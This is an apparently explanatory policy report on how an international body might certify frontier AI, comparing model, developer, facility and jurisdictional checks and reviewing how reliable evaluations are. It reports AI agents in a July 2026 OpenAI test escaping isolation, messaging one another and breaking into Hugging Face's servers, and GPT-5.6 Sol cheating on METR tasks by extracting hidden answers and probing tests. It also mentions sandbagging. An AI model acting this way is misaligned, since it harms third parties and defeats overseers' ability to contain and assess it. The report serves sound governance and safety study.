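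The call has since had some influence on another declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026), which the French president's office published on 9 November and which lists the September call among the efforts that laid the groundwork for cooperation. In its first commitment, policymakers, researchers and developers undertake to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, with shared technical standards and tools. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed. The signatories therefore include American developers, whose government had not joined the September call. The French safety group CeSIA complains that the Paris Call lacks means of enforcement, and a common framework would indeed leave open who applies it and what happens to a model that does badly.

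### The scientists' letter and its two tasks

On 13 October, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published an open letter asking for a narrower international body. It would oversee how developers contain AI systems with advanced cyber abilities, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. It would also set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which should eventually become public.

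The scientists want frontier models to be air-gapped (physically cut off from outside networks) at first and subject to independent oversight. They want any organisation that builds or tests such models to adopt strict containment immediately, while governments work on a formal regime.

In *400 учёных потребовали международного надзора за продвинутыми ИИ-моделями* (2026), a University of Toronto professor explained that models breaking out of isolation during testing directly prompted the scientists' letter. This points to a gap in the call by Stubb and Støre, because mandatory testing before deployment will not prevent an accident during the test. The rule could even lead to more breaches if every developer had to test its models for hacking skills and used a poorly sealed environment. A testing requirement therefore also needs something like the scientists' containment standard.

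Neither of the body's two tasks is certification. When the body writes a containment standard, it does not declare that any particular laboratory meets it. It could also inspect laboratories and certify those that comply, but the certificate would apply to the facility, and B would still not know what A's model can do. How well a laboratory is sealed does not show whether the model inside is harmless or has expert knowledge of pathogens.

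The registry would record incidents after they happened, for instance that a model had left its test environment in March and reached a hospital's network. Other laboratories could learn from the entry and close the same gap. In aviation, too, investigators record accidents so that others can avoid them, while separate regulators decide whether an aircraft is fit to fly. An empty record is also poor evidence of safety, because the laboratory may have failed to notice an accident or decided not to report it. Someone would have to check the reports before B could rely on them.

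The scientists' body might expose fewer secrets than a certifier would. An inspector can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet without seeing the model's weights or the test questions. States A and B also share an interest in containment, since a model that escapes from A's laboratory may attack systems in either country.

However, strict isolation would make outside evaluation harder. A foreign institute could not test an air-gapped model over the internet, so its staff would have to travel to the developer's site or trust the developer to run the test. Evaluators would also have to build sealed imitations of the websites and networks an AI agent normally uses. These are expensive and may give a less realistic picture of the agent's abilities. Any body that took on the tasks in both proposals would have to decide how much access to give up for containment.

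Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents are mainly engineering failures, not signs of an existential risk. His argument is a reason to doubt the more alarming interpretation of the incidents, but it hardly counts against the letter's main request, because containment standards are a way to prevent engineering failures. A few days before the letter appeared, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said that the EU's AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue AI systems. Even if the Act works well, it applies to only one market, and von der Leyen, who heads the Commission in which Virkkunen serves, had signed the September call for governments to explore something wider.

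### Where the proposals stand at the UN

The UN had considered an AI agency before. In 2024 an advisory body appointed by the Secretary-General decided not to recommend one for the time being, and instead recommended lighter arrangements, including a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. It thought that states might need a stronger institution, with powers of monitoring, verification and enforcement, if the risks became more serious. The leaders who signed the September call are in effect asking whether the risks are now serious enough to need one.

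The General Assembly set up the panel and the dialogue in August 2025. Governments supported them for different reasons, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 developing countries and China, stressed sovereignty, technical help and developing countries' full participation in shaping the rules. Denmark, speaking for the EU, stressed the panel's scientific independence and welcomed the Assembly's consensus.

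That consensus ended in November 2026, when the Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic and financial questions, voted on a Russian draft resolution about the same two bodies. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Russian reports give the same votes for and against, but 42 abstentions. The United States and the EU objected to the draft. China, India and Brazil voted for it, and Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it, according to 72news.ru's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), which relays the news agency TASS.

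The draft is a statement of support for the panel and the dialogue. It would affirm the UN's central role in discussions of non-military AI and stress human rights. *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the draft also opposes the monopolisation of AI by a few countries and companies and calls for wider access for developing countries. The draft would not set a threshold, impose a duty to admit inspectors or create an agency that tests models. The panel would continue to summarise research, and the dialogue would remain a forum for discussion. The draft still needs the approval of the full General Assembly, which is due to consider it in December.

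It is unclear what the vote means for the institution that Stubb and Støre want, because some governments may have voted against Russia as the sponsor more than against the text. Russia's deputy envoy, Dmitry Chumakov, told Sputnik that Western countries had used pretexts to delay decisions, but he was defending his own draft. The split does suggest that a new institution would be hard to fund through the UN. The UN Charter requires a two-thirds majority of the members voting on budgetary questions, and 79 votes out of 136 is only 58%.

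The two camps also want different things from the UN. The September call is mainly about testing, standards and verification, with access to AI's benefits as a condition. The Russian draft makes access a main demand and has no obvious place for verification. A bargain between them might resemble the IAEA's dual mandate, under which poorer states get help with a technology and accept checks in return. The United States and China would have to supply most of the technology and open most of the laboratories to checks.

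## What receives the certificate: a model, a developer, a facility or a jurisdiction

The 22 leaders left open what their institution would certify. Most earlier designs would examine models or states, while the scientists' letter concerns the sites where developers build and test models. The choice affects what an inspector has to see, what goes unchecked, how soon a certificate goes out of date, which secrets might leak and who is responsible for a mistake.

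### Models

A model certificate answers B's question most directly. An evaluator tests A's model for skill in virology, and the certificate confirms that the score is below the agreed limit. The evaluator needs access to the model, at least through an API and preferably to the weights, but doesn't have to read the company's records or interview its staff.

However, the score belongs to one version of the model in one set-up. Suppose A's model passes in January with a filter that blocks dangerous questions and no access to the internet. In February the developer adds a search tool, and in March it relaxes the filter because biology students have complained. The weights are the same as in January, but the test no longer describes what the public can use. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call this configuration drift and warn that a finding can become misleading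 within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse automatically when an important one changes. Federico Fusco of Alfaisal University likewise argues that a rating should cover the model as its developer will deploy it, and that evaluators should revisit the rating after an update or a failure of the safeguards, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*

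Copies of a certified model are harder to deal with, because a customer may train one further or a thief may run one without the filter. Auditors can check that the public service behaves like the certified model, but they can't check a copy on someone else's computers, and nobody can recall weights that have left the developer's control. An evaluator who used a poor test should answer for it, and so should a developer who relaxed a filter without asking for a new test. Responsibility is less clear if a customer's retraining brought out a dangerous skill, because the evaluator, the developer and the customer can each blame the other two.

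The EU AI Act attaches its duties to models, but the companies that provide the models must carry out those duties. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the Act with Californian and New York laws under which developers mainly assess and disclose their own risks. The EU's AI Office can evaluate a model itself, but a provider doesn't need an outside tester's certificate before selling a model. The Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

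### Developers

A model certificate covers only one model, but a frontier developer has many, including partly trained versions, research models, previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and in-house tools with wider permissions than the public product. If A's leading company submitted only its best-behaved model, an accurate certificate could still give B a false impression of the company.

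Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the developer as a whole, covering its models, its security systems, its computing hardware and how it uses that hardware, and how its staff make decisions. For example, a company might guard its public service well but leave the stored weights exposed, and a thief who took the weights could use the model without the public safeguards. At least two frontier developers have already lost trade secrets to theft. The paper's 48 authors include Robert Trager and Ben Harack, who also worked on the IAIO proposal.

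The paper describes four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 takes from a few weeks to a few months. The auditors test one system through an API, read a limited set of internal documents and largely take the company at its word.
- Level 2 takes several months or more. The auditors interview staff in different departments, read records of decisions and repeat a sample of the company's own tests.
- Level 3 lasts for years. The auditors have full access to every model, can examine any decision, and watch major training runs as they happen.
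- Level 4 is continuous and assumes that the company may be trying to deceive the auditors. Several independent teams make surprise inspections, and specialists take sample hardware apart to look for tampering.

Brundage and colleagues estimated, with "very high uncertainty", that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and a level 3 or 4 audit would cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered level 1 feasible and expected level 2 to be feasible by the middle of the year. They thought levels 3 and 4 might be ready in early and late 2027, respectively, but only if large investments began soon.

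The lower levels could be useful to customers and insurers. B needs more than level 3, because a very sceptical party, the paper concedes, wouldn't rely on a level 3 audit when the stakes were very high. Level 4 is meant to provide "treaty-grade" confirmation, and the paper suggests it might one day be used to verify cooperation between the United States and China. It would probably need government involvement and perhaps auditors from several countries. A developer certificate that satisfies a hospital is therefore likely to exist well before one that satisfies B.

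Parts of a developer certificate would last longer than a model certificate. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as safety culture and incident handling, once or twice a year. A new training run, a release or an accident would prompt an extra review, and software would continuously monitor filters and other settings.

This kind of audit exposes more secrets than any other, because auditors may see training methods, chip allocations and the minutes of safety meetings. To limit this exposure, they could work at the company's offices on its devices, and different auditors could see different parts of the business. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested a method that protects both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions, but only on small systems that weren't in public use. If a company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage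 and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do.

A company can follow every step of its release checklist and still miss a model's dangerous skill because its virology test was too easy. The company would have to answer for the model, and the auditors for having approved the checklist. But the auditors may be reluctant to find fault. The paper cites the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what happens when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. Belfield expects only five to ten frontier developers, so a firm that specialized in auditing them could hardly avoid this dependence if the developers paid for the audits. At level 3, the paper would require the money to come from somewhere else. It also calls for a public body to supervise the auditors.

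#### Illinois's audits from 2028

Illinois has taken the largest step towards compulsory audits of developers. Its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10^26 operations. From 1 January 2028, each must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance with the Act and its internal controls.

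Wilson Sonsini says the auditor can see unredacted documents, subject to confidentiality rules that the developer sets. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. The developer then has 30 days to publish a redacted copy of the report and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

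The report is not a licence, and a favourable one would reassure B only to a limited extent. The Act requires each developer to write a framework for managing catastrophic risk, but the developer chooses the thresholds. An auditor could find that A's company had faithfully followed a framework with a very lenient threshold for virology. The penalties are also small for companies of this size. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, which is 0.6% of the revenue of the smallest developer covered.

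The Illinois law covers models that the public never sees. A developer's framework must address risks from its internal use of its models, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).

### Facilities

A facility is the easiest of the four to inspect. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, read its power meters and check whether its test machines are connected to the internet. Belfield describes another check, in which an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that fails to reply in time may be in use for an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use, but not what it is computing.

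A certificate could also cover the site's defences. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. In 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which a developer could probably stop a criminal gang or a disloyal employee. Stopping a hostile state would take a higher level.

A chip count is accurate only until chips are next delivered or removed, so the MIRI draft requires a new declaration at least every 90 days. A certificate that a facility is isolated could become invalid much sooner, because an engineer can open a connection in minutes. Inspectors don't need to see the model weights or training code for either check, but the location and size of a large site may be secret, especially if the armed forces use it.

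The operator is responsible for a false chip count, but the operator may be a cloud company that rents its chips to the developer. If it truthfully reports that a tenant used 2,000 chips for three months, the facility certificate is accurate even if the tenant's model turns out to have expert-level knowledge of virology. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so the finished model can then be moved to a small cluster elsewhere that inspectors might never notice.

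### Jurisdictions

The IAIO auditors that Trager and colleagues describe would see fewer commercial secrets than an auditor inside a company. Their findings could also stay valid longer, since laws and staffing usually change more slowly than models. However, the FAA's two-year limit on inactive ratings suggests that the findings would still need regular renewal.

A good law may also exist long before anyone can tell whether it works. The Illinois Act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't begin until a year later. An international auditor who visited in mid-2027 would find a statute and a regulator but no audit reports, and could certify the state only by trusting its intentions.

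It is also unclear which jurisdiction the auditor should certify. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, but only Illinois requires independent audits. Levi and colleagues note that the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws of this kind. A certificate for the United States would have to rest on three different state laws or wait for a national one. A company based in one jurisdiction can also train its model in a data centre in a second and sell it in a third. Regulators in the first two might each think the other was responsible.

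When a jurisdictional certificate proves wrong, the state is accountable for its regulator, but all its companies bear the penalty. If one of ten developers in a state deceived the regulator and the state lost its certificate, the nine honest developers would lose their export markets too. The nine therefore have a good reason to want a strong regulator.

### Where the designs fit

The table sorts the designs by what each would check. A dash means that the design gives that object little or no role.

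| Design | Model | Developer | Facility | Jurisdiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's essay of 2023 | Tests and limits on deployment | Audits and security rules | Tracking of computing power | – |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Standard tests | Possible audits | Possible inspections | Possible audits of laws and enforcement |
| International AI Organization | Licence from the home regulator | Licence from the home regulator | Licence from the home regulator | Certificate from the IAIO |
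| International AI Agency and Secure Chips Agreement | Tests by national institutes | Review of compliance | Inspection of the largest sites | Condition for buying advanced chips |
| Network of testing institutes | Joint tests, no certificate | – | – | – |
| UN roadmap of Camelli and de Mooij | Common methods and documentation | – | – | Recognition of equivalent rules |
| Compute caps of Miotti and Wasil, Bilge, and PauseAI | Limits on training runs | – | Monitoring to enforce the limits | – |
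| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Tests during development | Private audits | Inspection of data centres | – |
| MIRI draft | Approval of training runs | Monitoring of researchers | Declaration and inspection of chips | – |
| Call by 22 leaders | Tests before deployment | Safety protocols | – | – |
| Scientists' letter | – | – | Containment standard | – |

The other three bodies that Ho and colleagues describe would not certify anything. Stauffacher's treaty on extreme risks and OpenAI's 2026 plans for an international body are too general to tell what would receive a certificate.

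Both the IAIO and Belfield's agency involve models, developers, facilities and jurisdictions. The IAIO would normally leave the first three to the home regulator, while Belfield's inspectors would deal directly with companies and data centres.

Most of the treaties focus on models and chips and include much less on how a company is run. That gap matters for the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face because many of the failures were organisational.

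### One breach, four certificates

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The AI agents running on these models were supposed to be cut off from the internet and, in most of the tests, from one another. They found ways around both restrictions, and some of them, without instructions from any person, broke into Hugging Face while looking for solutions to the test.

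OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also got into OpenAI's own systems. Biometric Update reports that the UN's scientific panel called the incident "one of the clearest real-world warnings yet" of how people might lose control of AI.

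**A model certificate.** If developers needed a certificate only for release, the research model would never have needed one. GPT-5.6 Sol might have passed in the form that customers use. OpenAI (2026) maintains in its technical report that its product safeguards would have flagged the incident as unsafe, but it had reduced them for the tests. A certificate for the product would not have applied to the same model with reduced safeguards.

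A rule that applied from the start of training would have covered the research model. The IAIO's model licence and the Conditional AI Safety Treaty both work this way for training runs above their thresholds. But the breach happened during the kind of test that such a rule requires. OpenAI was testing what its models could do and which safeguards they would need before release. An evaluator might eventually have refused the model a certificate, but by then the agents could already have reached Hugging Face.

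An audit for a developer certificate would have covered OpenAI's research model whether or not the company meant to release it. It could also have found that warnings were failing to reach the right people, which a chip count or a virology test would not have revealed. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a message for other agents on 12 May, and an internal team noticed such messages and some forbidden internet access later that month. The people who led the response to a security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant these findings were. Axios reports that a monitoring tool had also raised an alarm on 27 June, and that the staff on call decided the test could continue.

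The auditors would have needed to be there at the right time, though. Sixty days passed between the first message and the first commands on Hugging Face's servers, so an auditor who came on one random day a year would have had about a one in six chance of arriving in that period. A level 1 audit of a different model would probably have missed the problem. At level 2, the auditors would have read the records of how staff pass on warnings, but only for a sample of systems. Level 3, with its continuous access, would have had the best chance of finding the problem, but it wasn't yet feasible.

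If the Illinois audits had already begun, the question of internal models would have come up, but this danger might not have counted as serious enough. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, and the reported harm to Hugging Face seems to have been far smaller.

An inspector certifying the facility by counting chips and checking the declared training runs would have found nothing wrong, because OpenAI's chips were doing the work the company had assigned them. A certificate for containment, the subject of the scientists' letter, would have been much more relevant and would have applied to every model in the test environment, released or not.

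Such a certificate could have been wrong for two reasons. First, the agents were isolated on paper, and an inspector could have learned otherwise only by attacking the system. Second, the environment changed. OpenAI finished rebuilding the affected service on 8 July, and the agents got back onto the internet the same day. An approval from June would no longer have described the system, and one issued on the morning of 8 July might have been false by the evening.

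**A jurisdictional certificate.** If the United States had had a national regulator for the IAIO to certify, the certificate would have shown that the regulator was competent, but not that this test was safe. The regulator would have been most useful after the test. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had six days at OpenAI's premises to study what the agents had done, and reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research group. OpenAI could redact their report, although they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from exceptions they mark.

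The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has since asked for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents, and that these investigations could take weeks or months and would need deep access. A regulator with the right powers could order such an investigation. Otherwise, investigators depend on an invitation or on officials such as Alabama's attorney general, who subpoenaed OpenAI in August.

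A developer certificate and a containment certificate would have covered the unreleased model most directly, but neither would have been certain to prevent the breach. The EU's duties on model providers probably wouldn't have applied to a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

### Layers, and what they cost

Since the gaps differ, a regime could combine several checks. Inspectors would examine data centres, and auditors would examine developers. The home regulator would supervise both, and an international body would certify the regulator. Evaluators would still test individual models, but they would know how the developer had chosen the models and what else it was running.

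The main benefit is that one set of findings can expose a lie in another. Suppose inspectors at A's large data centre work out that its chips could have performed 3 × 10^26 operations in the past 90 days, but the company's records account for only 2.4 × 10^26. The missing fifth, 6 × 10^25 operations, is three times the amount used to train GPT-4. It could be idle time and repairs, or a model that nobody has declared. Noticing the gap requires both the company's records and the chip count. Brundage and colleagues likewise treat a gap in the accounts as a possible sign that a company either doesn't understand its own activities or is trying to mislead its auditors.

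A layered system also divides confidential information among the bodies involved. The inspector sees the chips, the auditor sees the company's decisions, and the international certifier might see only a sample of the regulator's reports. B could then have some influence over the certifier without any of its nationals entering A's laboratories.

As with the IAIO, however, B would have to trust A's regulator, which might order the auditors and inspectors below it to keep quiet. To protect B, at least one of the lower layers would need people who don't answer to A, such as international inspectors at the data centres or foreign members of the audit team. This would give B more confidence but expose more of A's secrets.

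Several certificates can create false confidence if they all rest on the same evidence. Suppose the auditor accepts the company's computer logs, the regulator accepts the auditor's report, and the certifier accepts the regulator's file. A single false log could then lead to three approvals. The crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which Brundage and colleagues cite, showed how badly a respected safety system can fail when it leaves too much certification to the manufacturer. Each body therefore needs some evidence of its own, which means repeating part of the work.

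If a continuous audit cost $5 million a year, auditing ten developers would cost $50 million, about five times the annual budget of the US testing centre, before paying for inspectors, evaluators and the international certifier. This is little compared with what frontier developers spend on chips, but a shortage of people who understand both AI security and auditing may limit the work more than money does. Brundage and colleagues list expanding the profession quickly without lowering its quality among the most urgent problems.

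Small developers could also suffer if they had to satisfy four sets of officials before a release. Biometric Update reports that Fusco would limit the extra duties to cases where a model has serious cyber abilities and the exposure to harm is foreseeable. That would spare most companies, but like Stauffacher's narrow treaty, it would depend on tests to identify the models it covered.

Governments would also have to decide which international body did what. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN Framework Convention on AI Safeguards. He pointed to the International Telecommunication Union as a model for technical standards and to the IAEA as a model for verification. He would start more modestly, with comparable testing methods and shared incident reports. The proposal does not settle whether one country would have to recognise another's evaluation,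 or whether the international body could enforce the rules itself.

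## Whether the tests are good enough to carry a certificate

Any scheme that certifies models, or singles out dangerous ones for stricter rules, depends on a test. Before B can rely on a certificate for A's model, the test behind it has to meet four conditions. It must measure how much the model would help someone do harm. Competent testers working separately must get much the same result. They must know how far that result could be wrong. Neither the developer nor the model should be able to game the test.

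Researchers published a good deal of evidence on these conditions in 2026. Much of it comes from mathematics, programming or puzzle tests, which were not designed to support a certificate. The evidence is still informative because people who write and score virology tests face the same problems.

### From exam questions to the laboratory

Frontier models now outperform experts on some written biology tests, including some on how to fix a failed experiment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ability helps a beginner in a real laboratory. Luca Righetti, one of its senior authors, wanted randomised trials of this kind as evidence that could justify a pause.

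The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and divided them at random into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but only one could use language models, and it had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the methods or told them which materials to use.

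The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. All three were completed by 4 of the 77 people with access to AI models (5.2%) and 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). More people with access succeeded at growing cells (68.8%, compared with 55.3% of those without), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people with access than without reached the step. Hong and colleagues combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI help multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

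A certifier who relied on written tests would therefore have overestimated how much these models helped. Participants often struggled to get accurate answers from the models, especially about DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube their most useful resource.

But the trial doesn't show that the models were harmless either. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the results are compatible with anything from a large reduction in the completion rate to more than a doubling. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, from 6.6% to 13.2%, would need about 640 participants, four times as many as this one had.

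Trials are also slow. The laboratory work ended on 22 August 2025, but the paper is dated 18 February 2026, and developers had released newer models by then. If a regulator required a trial before each release, it would delay the model by months. Without that requirement, the results would arrive after newer models were already in use.

Hacking tests also differ from real attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute uses a "cyber range" called The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to take over in 32 steps. The institute estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. For this reason, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reaches no conclusion on whether Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, could attack a well-defended system.

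Testers also have to decide whether to measure what a model can do or what it tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that showing a system can do something reveals little about when it will. If the danger is a terrorist using a chatbot, ability matters most, because the terrorist supplies the intention. For an accident like the breach of Hugging Face, B would also need to know whether A's agents break into systems that nobody told them to attack.

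### One model, two set-ups

Recent results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much a score can depend on the tester's choices. The test is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score depends partly on how few moves the player takes. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two best scores for the same OpenAI model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

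The difference lies mainly in the harness, the software that passes each game to the model and returns its moves. ARC Prize's standard harness keeps only the notes the model writes down. The second harness uses features OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarises the record when it gets too long.

The amount of reasoning the testers allowed affected the score much less with OpenAI's features than under the standard harness. Across six settings, from no reasoning to the maximum, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% with the features. Under the standard harness it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, and did worse with a little reasoning than with none. The higher scores also cost less to obtain.

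Both scores are correct. ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other harness to find out what a model can do with its maker's own tools. It now publishes both scores and labels them, but news coverage can leave out the labels. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that TNW's own launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with an older model's 7.8%, although the two figures came from different harnesses.

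A certificate would have to specify the harness as well as the score. The ARC-AGI-3 scores show how much the harness can affect the result. To find out whether A's model is dangerous, testers should use the strongest harness that a capable user could build. To compare their models, A and B need the same harness for both, but it may suit one model better than the other. The network's joint exercises had already shown that honest testers must agree on such details before they can compare results.

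*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that measured safety can also differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between question formats, and that a tester can't predict the size of the gap from one format alone. If the pass mark fell inside that gap, the choice between multiple-choice and open questions could decide whether a model got its certificate.

### Mistakes in the questions

Even when testers agree on the method, the questions may be faulty. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems that experts wrote and checked. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* announced corrections to 135 problems and the removal of another 12, together 42% of the original 350.

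The main programming tests had similar problems. In February 2026, OpenAI recommended in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that developers move from SWE-bench Verified, whose answers had leaked into training data, to the newer SWE-bench Pro. Later that year, it withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* because it estimated that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken. AI agents working with a researcher had found 200 of the 731 tasks to be broken, and human engineers had found 249.

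Some tasks rejected correct programs for lacking details that the instructions had left out, and others accepted incomplete work. If the broken tasks were impossible to pass, the highest possible score would be about 73% by the agents' count, or 66% by the engineers'. The best models had scored 80.3%, so they must have passed some of the broken tasks. Lax marking probably explains part of this, and copying may explain some more. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the ranking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test after finding that some models took solutions from the projects' own records.

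If correct answers are marked wrong in a test of dangerous knowledge, a model looks safer than it is. Suppose A and B agree that a model must score below 20% on a set of virology questions, and A's model knows the answers to 25% of them. If correct answers to 30% of the questions are marked wrong, and the model's knowledge is spread evenly across the set, the model will score 17.5% and pass.

Testers can find and fix such mistakes, and AI has made this easier. But many people need to examine the questions, and a virology test has to stay secret. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Disclosure may be enough for a mathematics benchmark, but B would be unlikely to accept a virology test if A's leading developer had paid for it and seen some of the questions.

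### What ten runs can support

Even a perfect test question gives an uncertain result if the model attempts it only a few times. Mythos Preview completed the test The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. According to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10.

A model with a true success rate of 45% could easily succeed three times in one set of ten attempts and six times in another, so these results don't show that the rate doubled from 30% to 60%. A 95% interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. For 3 out of 10, the lower end is the rate at which a model would succeed three or more times in only 2.5% of sets of ten attempts, and the upper end is the rate at which it would succeed three or fewer times in only 2.5% of them. The table assumes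 that the attempts are independent and use the same settings.

| Successful attempts | Observed rate | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0–31% |
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| 6 of 10 | 60% | 26–88% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 21–40% |
| 60 of 100 | 60% | 50–70% |

If a treaty set the limit at a 50% success rate, the older checkpoint would pass and the newer one would fail, but the true success rate of either could be on the other side of the limit. These runs alone also do not show that the model improved. If the two checkpoints were equally able and succeeded nine times between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 37% of comparisons. The institute has better evidence of improvement from its other range, Cooling Tower, which the newer checkpoint completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the older one had failed to complete.

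Ten attempts can show that a model is able to do something, because one genuine success is enough, but they are much less useful for showing that it can't. A model that fails all ten could still have a success rate of 31%, since a model with that rate would fail ten times in a row about 2.5% of the time. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 attempts with no successes. At the institute's limit of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt, this would take about 30 billion tokens for one scenario.

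### When the model cheats

In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to measure its "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests contained.

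METR calculated the horizon in three ways. The last column of the table shows the result under a hypothetical rule that denies a certificate to any model with a horizon above 24 hours.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5–40 hours | Pass |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13–11,400 hours | Fail |
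| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – | Fail |

The same model, with the same answers, can pass or fail depending on how cheating is scored. METR usually counts cheating as failure, which makes sense if the aim is to credit only honest work. If a certificate used that rule, though, a model could get under the limit by cheating on tasks it was able to do properly. Counting cheating as success would credit the model with tasks it may not be able to solve. Leaving out those attempts avoids both mistakes, but it left METR with no data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

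Choosing a rule in advance would not settle the matter either. The intervals for the first two methods both include 24 hours, so under either method A's model would fail if A had to prove it was below the limit and pass if B had to prove it was above.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as robust. It still concluded that the model probably couldn't carry out AI research without people, but it based this on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. Experts can reasonably form a judgement this way, but a rival state would find it hard to accept such a judgement as the basis for a certificate, because part of the evidence came from the developer.

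METR also says that it worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its post. It reports that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can distort a result even if the model follows every rule of the test. The model may behave better than usual, or it may deliberately give poor answers (sandbagging).

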